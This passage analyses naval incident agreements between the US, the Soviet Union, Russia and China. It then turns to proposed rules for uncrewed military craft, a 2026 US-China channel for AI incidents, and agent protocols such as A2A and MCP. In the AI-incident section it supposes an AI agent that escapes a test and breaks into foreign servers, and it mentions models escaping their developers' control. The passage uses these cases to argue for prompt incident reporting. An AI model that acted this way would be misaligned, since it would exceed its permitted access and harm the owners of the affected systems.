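Other countries made agreements modelled on the 1972 one. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members that signed an agreement of this kind, including the United States. After the Soviet Union broke up, the 1972 agreement continued to apply between the United States and Russia.

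The agreement has not prevented dangerous flying. In April 2016, two Russian Su-24 attack aircraft repeatedly flew low past the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Baltic Sea. The same month, a Russian fighter performed a barrel roll around an American reconnaissance aircraft. In February 2017, an Su-24 passed within 200 yards of the destroyer USS Porter in the Black Sea, flying at 300 feet and more than 500 knots. That November, a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol aircraft.

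Winkler called the 2016 cases rare hiccups in a 44-year record. They may also reveal a limit of INCSEA, which works best when officers at sea create a danger that their superiors would prefer to avoid. If the Russian government wanted these flights as a warning, it would have learned nothing new from a complaint to its navy, and the admirals might have had no authority to stop the flights. The public evidence does not establish who ordered them or why.

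The meetings continued through this period, though Moss notes gaps of several years in the longer record. The two navies met at Newport in July 2017 and in Washington in July 2019. They did not meet in 2020 because of the pandemic. The U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) records a meeting on 25 May 2021, which covered interactions between ships and intercepts in the air.

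It is unclear whether they have met since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In May of that year, Winkler wrote that the war could justify withdrawing from some of the bilateral agreements. He thought it better to keep them because the negotiators had designed INCSEA for times when a commander's mistake could look like an act of war.

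## Incident agreements between the United States and China

American and Soviet officers argued about how close their ships should come to each other, but both navies wanted freedom to sail off other countries' coasts. The United States and China do not share that interest, so theirs is the harder case. Since 1998 they have agreed on much of the conduct that INCSEA covers, yet dangerous encounters have continued.

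Many of these encounters occur in China's exclusive economic zone (EEZ). An EEZ normally extends 200 nautical miles from the coast, and the coastal state controls the fish, oil and other resources in it. The American government holds that foreign forces may gather intelligence there without permission. The Chinese government considers such surveillance hostile and illegal. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012) states that all but a handful of countries regard the zone as international waters and airspace.

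### What the two governments have agreed

| Arrangement | Legal force | Whom it covers | What a commander should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, 1998 | Binding, but either side can leave on three months' notice | Delegations from the two defence ministries | Nothing specific |
| Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, 2014 | Voluntary | Warships, naval auxiliaries, submarines and naval aircraft of Pacific navies that adopt it | Keep a safe distance, make contact by radio and avoid acts that could look like an attack |
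| Rules of behaviour, 2014, with air rules added in 2015 | Voluntary | Military vessels and aircraft of the two countries | Follow the collision regulations and the 2014 code at sea, and similar rules in the air |

The consultative agreement (*Agreement Between the Department of Defense of the United States of America*, 1998, in "The World and Japan" Database) provides for an annual meeting of two or three days, led by an admiral or general from each side, as well as working groups and special meetings. Both sides must agree to each agenda item, and the details of the talks stay private. The duty to attend depends on available funds, and a side that cannot take part need only say so in writing.

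The annual meeting resembles INCSEA's, but INCSEA also listed forbidden acts that officers could use to judge a complaint. Officers meeting under the 1998 agreement had few rules to discuss that both sides had accepted, other than the collision regulations. American negotiators kept the words "incidents at sea" out of the agreement's title because the phrase had Cold War associations, according to a December 2023 article for the U.S. Naval Institute.

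The 2014 code came from the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, a regular meeting of the region's naval chiefs. They had considered a multilateral version of INCSEA in 1994 and dropped it, but kept the idea of shared signals. They approved the code by an overwhelming majority at Qingdao in April 2014, according to the U.S. Pacific Fleet. Officers interviewed for *Pacific Accord on Maritime Code Could Help Prevent Conflicts* (Rajagopalan, 2014) regarded the code as no more than a manual.

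The manual is sensible for ships that don't know each other. *洋上での不慮の遭遇をした場合の行動基準(CUES) v1.0* (2019) gives the code's text in English and Japanese. If an American and a Chinese destroyer meet by chance at night, either commander can call the other on VHF channel 16, normally in English. A commander who doesn't know the other ship's call sign addresses it as "UNKNOWN STATION" and adds its position, course and speed, so that its crew know the call is for them. The two commanders may then tell each other their intentions, but don't have to. The distance they should keep depends on visibility, traffic, how well both ships can manoeuvre and how well each commander understands the other's plans.

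The code also lists acts that a prudent commander "might generally avoid", such as aiming weapons or fire-control radar at another ship, lighting up its bridge or using harmful lasers. INCSEA, by contrast, forbids mock attacks outright. The code defines an unplanned encounter as ships or aircraft meeting "casually or unexpectedly", so it seems not to cover an interception that a commander has orders to carry out. The symposium will not arbitrate disputes.

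Seven months later the two defence ministers signed the bilateral rules. The preamble, in the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior for Safety* (2014), states that the collision regulations already apply to both navies. The ministries added air rules the following September in a supplement, introduced by the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior for Safety* (2015). The air rules say crews should comply "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements", as quoted in The Diplomat's *US China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015). Keeping a safe distance may not be compatible with a mission to drive away a surveillance aircraft.

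### The collision off Hainan in 2001

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance aircraft about 70 miles off Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot was lost at sea. The damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing on Hainan, where the Chinese authorities held its crew for eleven days.

The two militaries had no agreed rules for encounters in the air at the time, which may have contributed to the collision, but the pilots had decades of established practice in intercepting aircraft safely. Redden and Saunders attribute the collision to the Chinese pilot's manoeuvres, which they think were meant to deter the flight, whereas Beijing blamed the American crew. In the American account, the Chinese pilot created the danger on purpose but presumably did not intend to collide.

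The governments also disagreed about whether the EP-3 should have been there. A week earlier, a Chinese frigate had ordered the American survey ship USNS Bowditch to leave the EEZ. The 1998 agreement gave officers a forum to discuss both incidents. Pedrozo, a legal adviser in investigations under that agreement, records a special meeting in Guam in September and a working group in Beijing in December. Neither meeting resolved the dispute over surveillance.

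### The Impeccable and its towed cable

On 8 March 2009, five Chinese vessels harassed the surveillance ship USNS Impeccable about 75 miles south of Hainan while it towed a listening device on a long cable. One was a naval intelligence ship, and two were patrol vessels from civilian government agencies. According to Pedrozo, the other two were civilian cargo ships acting under the government vessels' direction, though a photograph in Redden and Saunders shows a trawler's crewman with a grappling hook, apparently trying to snag the cable. When attempts to snag the cable failed, the two non-government vessels stopped in front of the Impeccable, forcing it to make an emergency stop.

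Existing rules already covered this conduct. The collision regulations apply to trawlers and cargo ships as well as to warships, and no reading of good seamanship permits a crew to stop in another ship's path to block it. More information would not have helped. The IR2 signal helped American and Soviet crews avoid towed equipment, but a crew trying to hook the cable could have used the signal to locate it.

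An agreement between navies would have covered only the intelligence ship, which did not take part directly. Even INCSEA's 1973 protocol on non-military ships placed no duties on those ships' crews.

### The Decatur in 2018

In September 2018, the destroyer USS Decatur sailed near reefs that China occupies in the Spratly Islands to challenge Chinese claims there. A Chinese warship approached, and the two nearly collided. Unlike the incidents of 2001, when air rules were missing, and 2009, which involved civilian vessels, this encounter was between warships whose navies had both accepted the 2014 code and the bilateral rules. But the two countries still disagreed about who could sail there, and a commander was willing to endanger the ships over it.

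Mark Valencia, an adjunct scholar at China's National Institute for South China Sea Studies, drew that conclusion soon afterwards in Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement*. In his view, such encounters are deliberate intercepts meant to send a message, so rules for unplanned meetings cannot prevent them.

### When one side objects to the meeting itself

Redden and Saunders argue that the main problem is motive, because Chinese forces harass American ships and aircraft to raise the costs and risks of surveillance until the United States reduces it. A master in the crossing game uses the same tactic when he refuses to turn so that the other ship must. Safe conduct therefore cannot be a convention in Lewis's sense. However well the other crew behave, a commander with orders to drive a surveillance ship away does not want a safe and courteous encounter that leaves the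 ship where it is.

The Soviet government had better reasons to cooperate than China has. Redden and Saunders identify three: fear that an incident would escalate, détente, and surveillance operations that increasingly resembled the Americans' own. Since each navy sometimes watched the other and was sometimes watched, much as ships change roles under the crossing rule, restraint both constrained and protected each of them. In China's EEZ, the Americans do the watching, so a rule that protects surveillance there always favours the United States. The laboratory experiments on Chicken suggested that people are less likely to obey a rule that always favours the same side.

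Redden and Saunders thought this might change over 10 to 15 years, as China's navy grew and its economy depended more on access to distant seas. Eleven years later there was little sign of it. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's article, Admiral Samuel Paparo, then the nominee to lead American forces in the region, believed Chinese crews had orders "to be more aggressive".

In the 2014 rules, the United States and China tried to agree on conduct without agreeing on the law. Both sides had concluded that they could not reconcile their interpretations of it, according to a press report carried by U.S. Pacific Command. During the talks, Chinese officials raised the American surveillance flights, and the Pentagon answered that the flights would continue, the Lincoln Daily News reported.

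Such rules may still prevent accidents, even if routine encounters that go well rarely make the news. The analyst Michael O'Hanlon told NDTV in 2015 that the rules were meant for reckless or overly assertive captains. But rules for conduct during an encounter can do little when one side creates danger to prevent the encounter. To address that danger, the parties need to agree on who may be present, or at least have somewhere else to negotiate that question, as the American and Soviet governments did before their 1989 statement on innocent passage.

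### The argument for an agreement like INCSEA

Several American officers and scholars have wanted to copy INCSEA anyway. Admiral Timothy Keating suggested it in 2007, before taking over Pacific Command. Supporters argue that it would reduce miscalculation between two nuclear powers and give their officers a reliable channel for complaints. Valencia adds that INCSEA's rules for ships use "shall", whereas the arrangements with China mostly use "should" or "may". Under one of them, pilots decide what counts as "safe separation", so Chinese officers can consider an intercept professional when American officers call it unsafe. Valencia accepts that a binding agreement would not end the rivalry but thinks negotiating one would force the two sides to confront their different readings of the law.

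The U.S. Naval Institute's article, however, finds that the later arrangements already contain most of INCSEA's provisions, and it attributes the arrangements' weakness partly to who signed them. Warner and Gorshkov signed INCSEA on behalf of their heads of government, but the arrangements with China are between defence ministries. China's central government has repeatedly told its defence ministry to break off military contacts, usually over Taiwan. The INCSEA meetings, by contrast, continued through the early 1980s. The longest interruption the article mentions from that time is six months in 1985, after the killing of an American officer in East Germany.

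Privacy also made it easier to admit fault at INCSEA meetings. An American diplomat who attended two of them in the mid-1980s remembered a Soviet admiral admitting that a pilot had broken the agreement and promising to punish him. Today a navy may first learn of a complaint from a video on social media, and an admiral has little reason to admit a fault that the other side has already publicised.

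A signature from a head of government would make the talks more embarrassing to cancel. But the leaders who would sign have themselves ordered their ministry to break off contact. If Paparo is right that the aggression also came from them, signing would mean giving up a tactic they had chosen.

### How Pedrozo's objections have aged

Pedrozo's objection about the law of the sea has held up best. Pedrozo argued in 2012 that INCSEA worked because the American and Soviet navies both wanted freedom of navigation, and that China and the United States held opposite views that no incident agreement could reconcile. The 2014 rules left that dispute open, and the Decatur encounter followed. Pedrozo's fear that China would use the talks to extract limits on surveillance, starting with fixed distances from its territory, was too pessimistic. The 2014 memorandum applies "without prejudice to either Side's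 policy perspective" on military activities in the EEZ.

When asked about an incidents agreement, Admiral Gary Roughead, then head of the U.S. Navy, said existing rules already served that purpose: "We have one. It is called the rules of the road." Crews in the Impeccable and Decatur encounters did have rules to follow. Two further sets of rules in 2014 did not stop the deliberate encounters, which suggests that more rules of the same kind would add little. But this also means that the existing rules were not enough to keep crews safe.

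Pedrozo's worry that an agreement would raise the Chinese navy's standing now looks dated. In 2012 the United States had eleven aircraft carriers and China had none in service. China has since commissioned several, so the lack of an agreement did not hold its navy back. The objection that an agreement would imply a new Cold War has also weakened. Chinese officials once shared it but had set it aside by 2014.

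The objection about proxies is partly right. Pedrozo reported that Chinese military pilots had become more professional since 2001 and that most harassment now came from civilian agencies, cargo ships and trawlers, which an agreement between navies would not cover. But military encounters became dangerous again. American officials complained about an intercept of a P-8 patrol aircraft in 2014 and a fighter's close approach to a B-52 bomber in 2023. An agreement between navies would cover military aircraft like these, so its limited reach is not a reason to reject it altogether.

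### Coast guards and trawlers

The gap in coverage has grown most for coast guard vessels. Zlomek (2021), in *The Siren's Song of Coast Guard Behavioral Norms in the Western Pacific*, reports that most incidents between China and its neighbours have involved at least one coast guard vessel. China merged several civilian maritime agencies into its coast guard in 2013. By about 2021 the service had some 130 vessels of more than 1,000 tons, and its two largest were bigger than an American destroyer.

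Presidents Obama and Xi committed in 2015 to developing rules for their coast guards, but six years later none existed. China had said that the 2014 arrangements did not apply to its coast guard, which it then described as a civilian agency. In 2018 China moved its coast guard under the Central Military Commission, which commands its armed forces. Zlomek, a captain in the U.S. Coast Guard, argues that the bilateral rules now fit without amendment, because they cover "military vessels" and auxiliaries under the armed forces' exclusive control. The U.S. Coast Guard already follows the rules voluntarily in the region. Zlomek wonders whether China prefers its coast guard to remain unpredictable.

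Even on this reading, the agreement would not cover the vessels that blocked the Impeccable. A trawler that takes instructions from a patrol ship for one afternoon does not belong to the armed forces, and the armed forces would be unlikely to admit controlling it. An agreement that covers only vessels with a certain official status gives each side a reason to use other vessels. To avoid this, each government would have to answer for any vessel acting on its instructions, whatever its markings. The other side would then need evidence of those instructions. In 2009 the American crews had video of the civilian vessels' actions, which Pedrozo considers clear proof that the vessels were acting for the Chinese government, but Beijing could still have denied giving the order.

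### Talks that stop in a crisis

China cancelled the maritime safety talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the U.S. House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. When President Xi met President Biden in November 2023, he promised to reopen the military channels, and officers resumed the talks the following April. Unlike the Soviet navy, the Chinese government was willing to cancel its meetings with the Americans in protest.

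After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to sign a memorandum on improving crisis communication and preventing crises between their militaries. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's one-page statement gave few details. The leaders also agreed to set up a channel for incidents involving AI. The two militaries already had formal rules for a hotline by 2015. A hotline could help leaders explain a collision before either side retaliates, but only if Chinese officials keep answering during a dispute over Taiwan.

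## Incident rules for uncrewed military systems and for AI accidents

In March 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and the drone crashed in international waters. American officials said two fighters had first flown in front of the drone and dumped fuel on it. Russia denied that its aircraft had touched the drone.

If the Reaper had carried a pilot, the conduct the Americans described would have breached INCSEA, which requires caution in approaching the other side's aircraft. But INCSEA defines aircraft as manned, so its wording did not protect the drone. The agreement's definition of a warship also mentions a crew.

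Negotiators could easily rewrite these definitions. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), from the Washington research institute CNAS, expresses doubt that any confidence-building measure would have prevented the collision, because nothing stops a state that wants to violate one. That is probably true of the harassment, but the collision itself may have been unintended, since it also endangered the Russian pilot. A clear breach would also have given the U.S. Navy something specific to complain about. It had such a complaint in 1983, and by Admiral Foley's account the Soviet ships then stopped.

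### What changes when nobody is aboard

Nobody died over the Black Sea, which gave the United States less reason to retaliate. CNAS describes uncrewed craft as a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation, because a government can risk or destroy one without killing anybody. This may keep a crisis from getting worse, but it also makes interfering with uncrewed craft more tempting.

In the crossing game, a rule weakens when a ship's owner has less to lose. If the owner would lose *C* in a collision, a ship that should give way does better to hold on only when the chance that the other ship will move out of the way exceeds (*C* − 1)/(*C* + 1), which was 98% when *C* was 100. If the owner would lose only 10 because the vessel has no crew, the threshold falls to 9/11, or 82%. If the vessel is worth so little that *C* is below 1, the owner loses more by giving way than by losing the vessel, and does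 better to hold on whatever the other ship does. The crew of the other ship may still lose 100, so they have a strong reason to keep clear of a craft they believe is expendable. Compensation or the threat of retaliation could raise the owner's loss again.

An uncrewed craft may also have nobody to answer the radio calls in the 2014 code for unplanned encounters. A drone's remote pilot can reply only if the drone relays the call and the link works. A craft that steers itself may not recognise the call.

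A rival may provoke an uncrewed craft to see how it reacts. CNAS notes that the reaction could reveal the software's programming, or the training and doctrine of a remote pilot. Rivals can test crews this way too, but if software responds the same way every time, a few close passes may be enough to learn its rules.

It is also harder to tell whether anyone meant the craft to do what it did. It may have followed an order or malfunctioned. *AI and International Stability* (Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, CNAS, 2021) describes another possibility, in which the software works as its programmers intended but does something a commander on the spot would not have wanted. Leaders can tell a human officer to defend the country's territorial claims without starting a war, and expect the officer to work out what that means when a foreign ship comes too close. With an autonomous craft, they have to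 choose the responses in advance, for situations they cannot fully foresee.

In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre wrote that even the most advanced AI systems could not understand such broad guidance. AI models can now interpret it, though not always as the person giving it would want. But a navy that meets an unfamiliar craft does not know whether a capable model or a short list of fixed rules is steering it.

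Human crews misread situations too. In the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964, bad weather and false radar returns led Americans to believe that North Vietnamese torpedo boats were attacking. CNAS says the attack appears to have been imaginary, yet it helped bring the United States into direct war with North Vietnam. Autonomous navigation might prevent some accidents, since human error is the most common cause of collisions at sea. After an incident, however, a government can ask a crew what they saw and intended, whereas with an uncrewed craft it has to rely on logs that the other side may never see.

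### Proposed rules for uncrewed craft

Horowitz and Scharre proposed an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement, a counterpart to INCSEA for autonomous military systems. They argued for confidence-building measures on the grounds that all countries share an interest in preventing unintended war. The collision regulations work because of the same kind of shared interest, though that interest is weaker where one side gains from creating danger.

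The 2024 report develops the idea for American and Chinese craft at sea and in the air. It covers remotely piloted craft, autonomous craft and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before striking a target. It favours rules of conduct over a ban on autonomous weapons, on the grounds that both countries are likely to build them anyway. Each side would probably try to cut the other's communications in a war, and remotely piloted craft would be useless without them.

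The report proposes starting with existing rules. The 2014 code already mentions uncrewed aircraft but would probably need updating for fully autonomous ones, and the existing agreements would need amending to cover uncrewed surface ships. The 2026 code for autonomous ships doesn't fill this gap because it excludes warships.

The United States would first issue its own declaration, coordinated with allies and partners that have adopted the 2014 code, such as Japan, the Philippines and Australia. It would then negotiate a minimal set of measures with China through the two countries' existing maritime talks, and a fuller set later.

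| Proposed measure | Difficulty it addresses | What the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Standard signals, and radio frequencies for contact with crewed craft | Nobody aboard to read or answer a signal | Lights, markings and broadcasts |
| No blinding of navigation sensors or of control and communication systems | A blinded craft may be unable to avoid a collision | That its own craft has lost a sensor, though perhaps not who caused it |
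| Uncrewed aircraft minimise hazards to other aircraft | Dangerous approaches | Position, speed and routine conduct |
| Possible exclusion zones for armed uncrewed craft | Armed craft meeting in tense areas | The position of any craft it can detect, and sometimes the weapons |
| A way to indicate loss of control | A malfunction that looks like an attack | That the craft gave the signal, but not whether it was true |
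| No nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft | An accident involving a nuclear weapon | Very little |

A rule against blinding a drone's sensors is the counterpart of INCSEA's ban on shining lights at a ship's bridge. Jamming a drone's cameras injures nobody directly, but it may leave the drone unable to keep clear of a crewed ship.

### What an outsider can verify

CNAS recommends basing agreements on what the other side can observe. A navy can track where a craft goes, see its lights and compare its broadcasts with radar. It cannot easily tell whether software or a remote pilot is in control, how the craft will respond if somebody comes too close, which state owns it, or whether a private company is operating it for a government. In the Persian Gulf, for example, the company Saildrone has operated uncrewed vessels under contract for the U.S. Navy. Such arrangements could create a problem similar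 to the one with Chinese trawlers.

These limits make a mark for autonomous craft less useful, because outsiders cannot confirm that it is accurate. A navy could put the mark on a remotely piloted craft and later blame the software for something an officer had ordered.

A signal for loss of control has the same weakness. A ship that falsely signals that it is not under command may give itself away by manoeuvring normally, but a remote pilot could deliberately make a drone drift or turn erratically. Letting the other side disable any craft that gives the signal would discourage false signals, but it might also discourage honest ones, because a navy would not want a rival to disable its craft.

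CNAS does not entirely follow its own advice. It recommends banning nuclear weapons from uncrewed craft, but lists the presence of such weapons among the things outsiders cannot readily verify. An expert interviewed for the report also warned that the ban might conflict with a long-standing American policy of not discussing whether particular ships or aircraft carry nuclear weapons. Each government may still have its own reasons to keep such weapons under a crew's control, in which case the ban would be nearly self-enforcing.

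Countries would find it difficult to agree on inspections. According to CNAS, Chinese officials tend to see trust between countries as a precondition for verification, while Western governments usually hope that verification will create trust. Some Chinese experts also believe that the United States misused arms control inspections to gain an opening into Soviet society. Rules that each navy can check with its own radar and cameras avoid most of this dispute.

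### Why the rules might fail in a crisis

CNAS tested its options in a tabletop exercise, where participants work through a hypothetical crisis. The report warns that one or both sides may set the measures aside in a full-blown crisis between the United States and China, because uncrewed craft let them take risks at lower stakes. A tabletop exercise cannot predict what governments would do with real ships at risk. But the warning is plausible, because a government that wants to show resolve without killing anyone has a strong reason to use a drone aggressively.

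The proposals would let either side declare its uncrewed craft exempt from every rule except the nuclear ban, at any time and for as long as necessary. An open suspension is safer than a secret one, because the other side's crews learn that they can no longer rely on the rules. But the declaration would come at a time when the other government might take it as preparation for an attack.

The CNAS report itself sets out much of the sceptics' broader case. Successful agreements of this kind are rare. Negotiating one can use up trust, and parties break agreements that become inconvenient. A violation during a crisis can seem to justify retaliation, so a broken rule might leave the two sides worse off than no rule. Few major wars have begun by accident, which limits how much even a good agreement could achieve.

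Some of the report's examples support this case better than others. The report counts the Soviet navy's shouldering of American ships in the 1980s as a failure of INCSEA, but the 1988 collisions took place in Soviet territorial waters, where INCSEA did not apply. The near-collision with the Decatur in 2018 is a better example, since both navies had accepted rules that should have prevented it. India and China had several agreements to reduce tension along their border, but their troops still fought deadly clashes there from 2020. However, the troops used fists and clubs instead of firearms, and CNAS suggests that the agreements may have prevented more deaths.

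Past wars may also be a poor guide to how fast an incident could escalate now. In a naval war fought with missiles, the side that attacks effectively first has a large advantage, and Chinese military doctrine stresses sudden attack. A commander who thinks an attack has begun may have only minutes to decide whether a drone's behaviour was an accident. This time pressure strengthens the argument for rules that make ordinary encounters less alarming, even if neither side would follow them once fighting seemed likely.

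### The channel for AI incidents

Ships and aircraft move through places where others can watch them, but an AI model may cause harm on computers in another country before anyone outside the company that runs it knows there is a problem. In September 2026, at the end of President Xi's visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for such incidents.

Each government described the channel in a single sentence. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, used almost the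 same words, with "AI" in place of "SI". The governments also announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. Its next exchange would take place in November according to China, and "by November" according to the White House.

Officials had held talks in New York before the summit about early warnings of AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. But neither statement defined an incident, named the office that would send or receive an alert, or set a deadline for replying. They also contained no rules about what either country's AI systems may do. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

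The Chinese statement separately mentions the planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries. It does not say which arrangement would apply if, for example, a fault in the AI steering an uncrewed warship made it ram another ship. The military might treat the collision as a naval incident and the AI officials as a model failure. The two governments might then use different channels unless they agree on one beforehand.

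### What November added

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel should let either nation promptly alert the other to serious incidents "involving its models", according to a summary in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

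This made "serious" the channel's threshold but did not say how to judge whether an incident met it. One government might report any model that escapes its developer's control, while the other waits until a model has damaged something abroad. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

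Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He did not mention the incident channel in the remarks reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side has explained how the understanding will work. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

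The Shenzhen understanding is closer to a rule of conduct than anything in the September statements, but it would do little to govern encounters like the one over the Black Sea. Intercepting a drone is not a major military operation, and the Russian fighter had a human pilot. Compliance is also hard to check, since outsiders cannot readily tell whether a person or software is controlling a craft, let alone how carefully the person considered the decision.

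### Complaints and confessions

The channel most resembles the part of INCSEA that let the two navies contact each other after an incident. INCSEA combined this with published rules and a yearly review.

| | INCSEA | AI incident channel, as announced |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of conduct | Articles on manoeuvres, mock attacks and signals | None published |
| Reason to make contact | Conduct that appears to break a rule | A serious incident, without a definition |
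| Who makes contact | Naval attachés | Not announced |
| Review | Annual meeting of the two navies | A general AI dialogue, with no announced duty to review incidents |

Without agreed rules, officials can use the channel to report an incident but have no shared standard for calling it a violation. Officials had a similar difficulty under the 1998 maritime agreement.

The two arrangements also require different kinds of honesty. An INCSEA complaint usually concerned something the other side had done in plain view. In Bessent's description, a government reports a failure of its own country's models, perhaps before anyone else has noticed. The report may embarrass a leading company and reveal what its models can do. In a single incident, the reporting government bears a burden largely for the other's benefit, much like one of Sugden's academics cleaning the house before leaving. It has more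 reason to report if it expects to need a warning itself later.

It may also benefit immediately if the other side would otherwise mistake an accident for an attack. Suppose an American developer's AI agent gets out of a test and starts breaking into servers in Shanghai. Engineers there see an intrusion from the United States and cannot tell whether criminals, an intelligence agency or a faulty test caused it. If the American side called promptly, it could explain that nobody had ordered the intrusion and help the engineers block it.

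Before that call can happen, the developer has to notice the escape and tell an American agency. Officials have to judge it serious, know whom to contact in Beijing and get permission to admit the fault. Meanwhile the agent keeps working. A duty to call within a fixed time, even with incomplete information, would shorten this process.

The Chinese officials would then have to decide whether to believe the explanation, knowing that a government could also describe a deliberate operation as an accident. The American side is suspicious too, since Bessent said in November that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks. A caller could make the explanation more credible by supplying details that the engineers can check against their own records, such as the times and source addresses of the intrusions. Promising to stop the agent would also help if the agent then stopped.

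When the responsible side has not noticed the problem, the two governments could borrow the procedure for interference with command networks from the 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities. Under an AI equivalent, the Shanghai engineers' government could make the first call, and American officials would have to investigate even if no one had established intent.

Regular meetings would give officials practice before they had to make such a call. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly. But CNAS observes that China seems to treat military contacts as a reward for better American behaviour, even though they may be most useful when relations are at their worst.

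### Telling the affected company

Both governments and companies need to be warned. AI developers' agents affected outside companies' systems in 2026, so it matters how those companies were told. The September statements do not require a developer to notify either a government or the affected company.

If the developer stays silent, the affected company has to find the intrusion in its own logs and trace the agent to its owner. A useful notice would go to someone with the authority to act and include which systems the agent accessed, when it accessed them, and whether it had stopped. The developer might prefer to investigate fully before admitting a fault, but the affected company could need to change its passwords within the hour. A short first notice, followed by corrections, would help that company more than a complete account a month later.

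## How AI agents identify themselves and exchange messages today

A company can trace an AI agent that breaks into its servers to the agent's owner only if the agent leaves reliable evidence of who runs it. Anyone contacted by an unfamiliar agent on legitimate business may also need to know who runs it. Developers now have common formats for messages between agents and ways to sign those messages. They agree much less on whether an agent must identify itself, or on how it should behave once it has.

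An agent protocol is a published format that AI agents use to exchange messages with tools or other agents. Google released the main protocol for messages between agents, Agent2Agent (A2A), in April 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, has maintained it since August 2026. The foundation's guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains the current version, which dates from March 2026.

### One order under Agent2Agent

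Suppose the restaurant's agent from the earlier example needs to order leeks from the unfamiliar wholesaler, and both agents use A2A. The restaurant's agent first fetches the wholesaler's agent card, a file at a fixed path on the wholesaler's website. The card gives the agent's name, its skills, the addresses where it accepts messages, and the method of authentication. A2A has no standard directory of agents, so the restaurant's agent must already have the wholesaler's web address or find it in a catalogue.

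The card describes each skill with a name, a short description, tags and sample requests, but A2A doesn't define what these mean. One wholesaler might list "produce ordering" and another "vegetable supply". The restaurant's agent, or the software that directs it, has to judge whether either can deliver ten kilos of leeks by morning.

The card also lists the types of connection the wholesaler accepts, in order of preference. The restaurant's agent uses the first one it supports and states which version of A2A it is using. It then presents a credential of the kind the card specifies, and the wholesaler decides whether to accept it.

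Next, the restaurant's agent sends the order in a message. The wholesaler's agent can answer a simple question directly, but for an order it would normally create a task with its own identifier. The task then moves through a fixed set of states.

| Type of state | Name | What it could mean for the leeks |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Submitted, working | The wholesaler's agent has the order and is checking stock |
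| Interrupted | Input required | It has only half the leeks and asks whether to send those |
| Interrupted | Authorisation required | It needs someone to approve an order this large |
| Final | Completed, failed, cancelled or rejected | The order is confirmed, or it isn't |

The restaurant's agent waits until the task ends or is interrupted, unless it asks for an immediate reply. For slow jobs, it can check back from time to time, keep a connection open for updates, or give the other agent an address to send them to. The finished product, called an artifact, might be a confirmed order with a delivery time. Payment needs further rules, and the Agentic AI Foundation describes a separate protocol for it that can carry proof of authorisation within an A2A exchange.

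The current version also lets an agent list the tasks it has open with another agent. In the earlier example, a dropped connection led to two deliveries if both agents resent the order. The restaurant's agent can now check whether the order exists before resending it, if its developer has programmed it to do so.

### Connecting an agent to its tools

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect agents to tools such as databases and calendars. Before that, each pairing of an agent with a tool might have needed its own format. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) describes MCP as the most widely used agent protocol.

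The restaurant's agent might use MCP to look up how many leeks are left in the kitchen, then use A2A to order more from a wholesaler's agent. MCP gives it a list of the operations a tool offers, and it calls one. When it hands over a task through A2A, it cannot see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plans. The wholesaler's agent may use MCP to check its own warehouse, but the restaurant's agent sees only that the task is in progress. A2A's designers therefore assumed that agents would know about as little of each other as strangers do, and the protocol lets them work together without making them easier to inspect.

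### A shared format and a shared rule

A message format ensures that agents can read each other's messages but, unlike a rule of conduct, doesn't establish what each agent will do. Suppose the wholesaler's agent replies that it has only half the leeks, and the restaurant's agent wants to ask a second supplier before answering. Both agents understand that the task is waiting for input. But the restaurant's agent can't tell from the format how long the wholesaler will hold the stock, and the wholesaler's agent can't tell whether the restaurant is placing the same order elsewhere.

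The American and Soviet navies had agreed on both signals and rules of conduct. The signal IR2 meant that a ship was towing equipment, and the collision regulations and INCSEA required other crews to keep clear of it. With only a signal book, a crew would have understood the signal but been free to cut the cable. Bucknall and colleagues quote the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge's description of protocols as defining "the 'rules of encounter' between agents", which fits the collision regulations better than it fits A2A.

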